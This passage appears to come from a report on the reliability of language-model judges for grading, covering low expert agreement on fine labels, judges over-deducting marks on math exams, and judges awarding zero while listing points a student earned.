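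A more serious problem is that people also find fine distinctions hard, and distinctions that experts can't draw consistently are a poor basis for comparing models. Before Mohammadi introduced the label for added claims, the author and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts. In the next round, which used the label, they agreed on 18 of 30. The rounds used different answers, and several disagreements were the author's own slips, but most of the judge's clear mistakes involved the new label. Redpine's three medical experts also disagreed often, mainly about whether an answer had stated a claim or not addressed it. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.49, below the preset minimum of 0.667, so the researchers declined to call either judge adequate.

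Sapkota and Murshed (2026) found in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* that judges sometimes deducted too many marks and overlooked valid partial reasoning. Telling the judges to give partial credit more liberally brought their marks closer to the human ones for every model family. Sapkota and Murshed wrote those instructions after seeing the early mistakes, so a new exam would be a stronger test of them.

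A judge can also assess the parts of an answer correctly but give the wrong total. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) examined judges that had strict instructions and gave many computer-science students zero on a question. In two sets of grades that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros came with an explanation that listed points the student had earned. The problem got worse in all five model families when the researchers stopped asking for a breakdown of the points, so that request didn't cause it. Having a program add up the listed points would prevent this error, but the points would still need checking against human marks.
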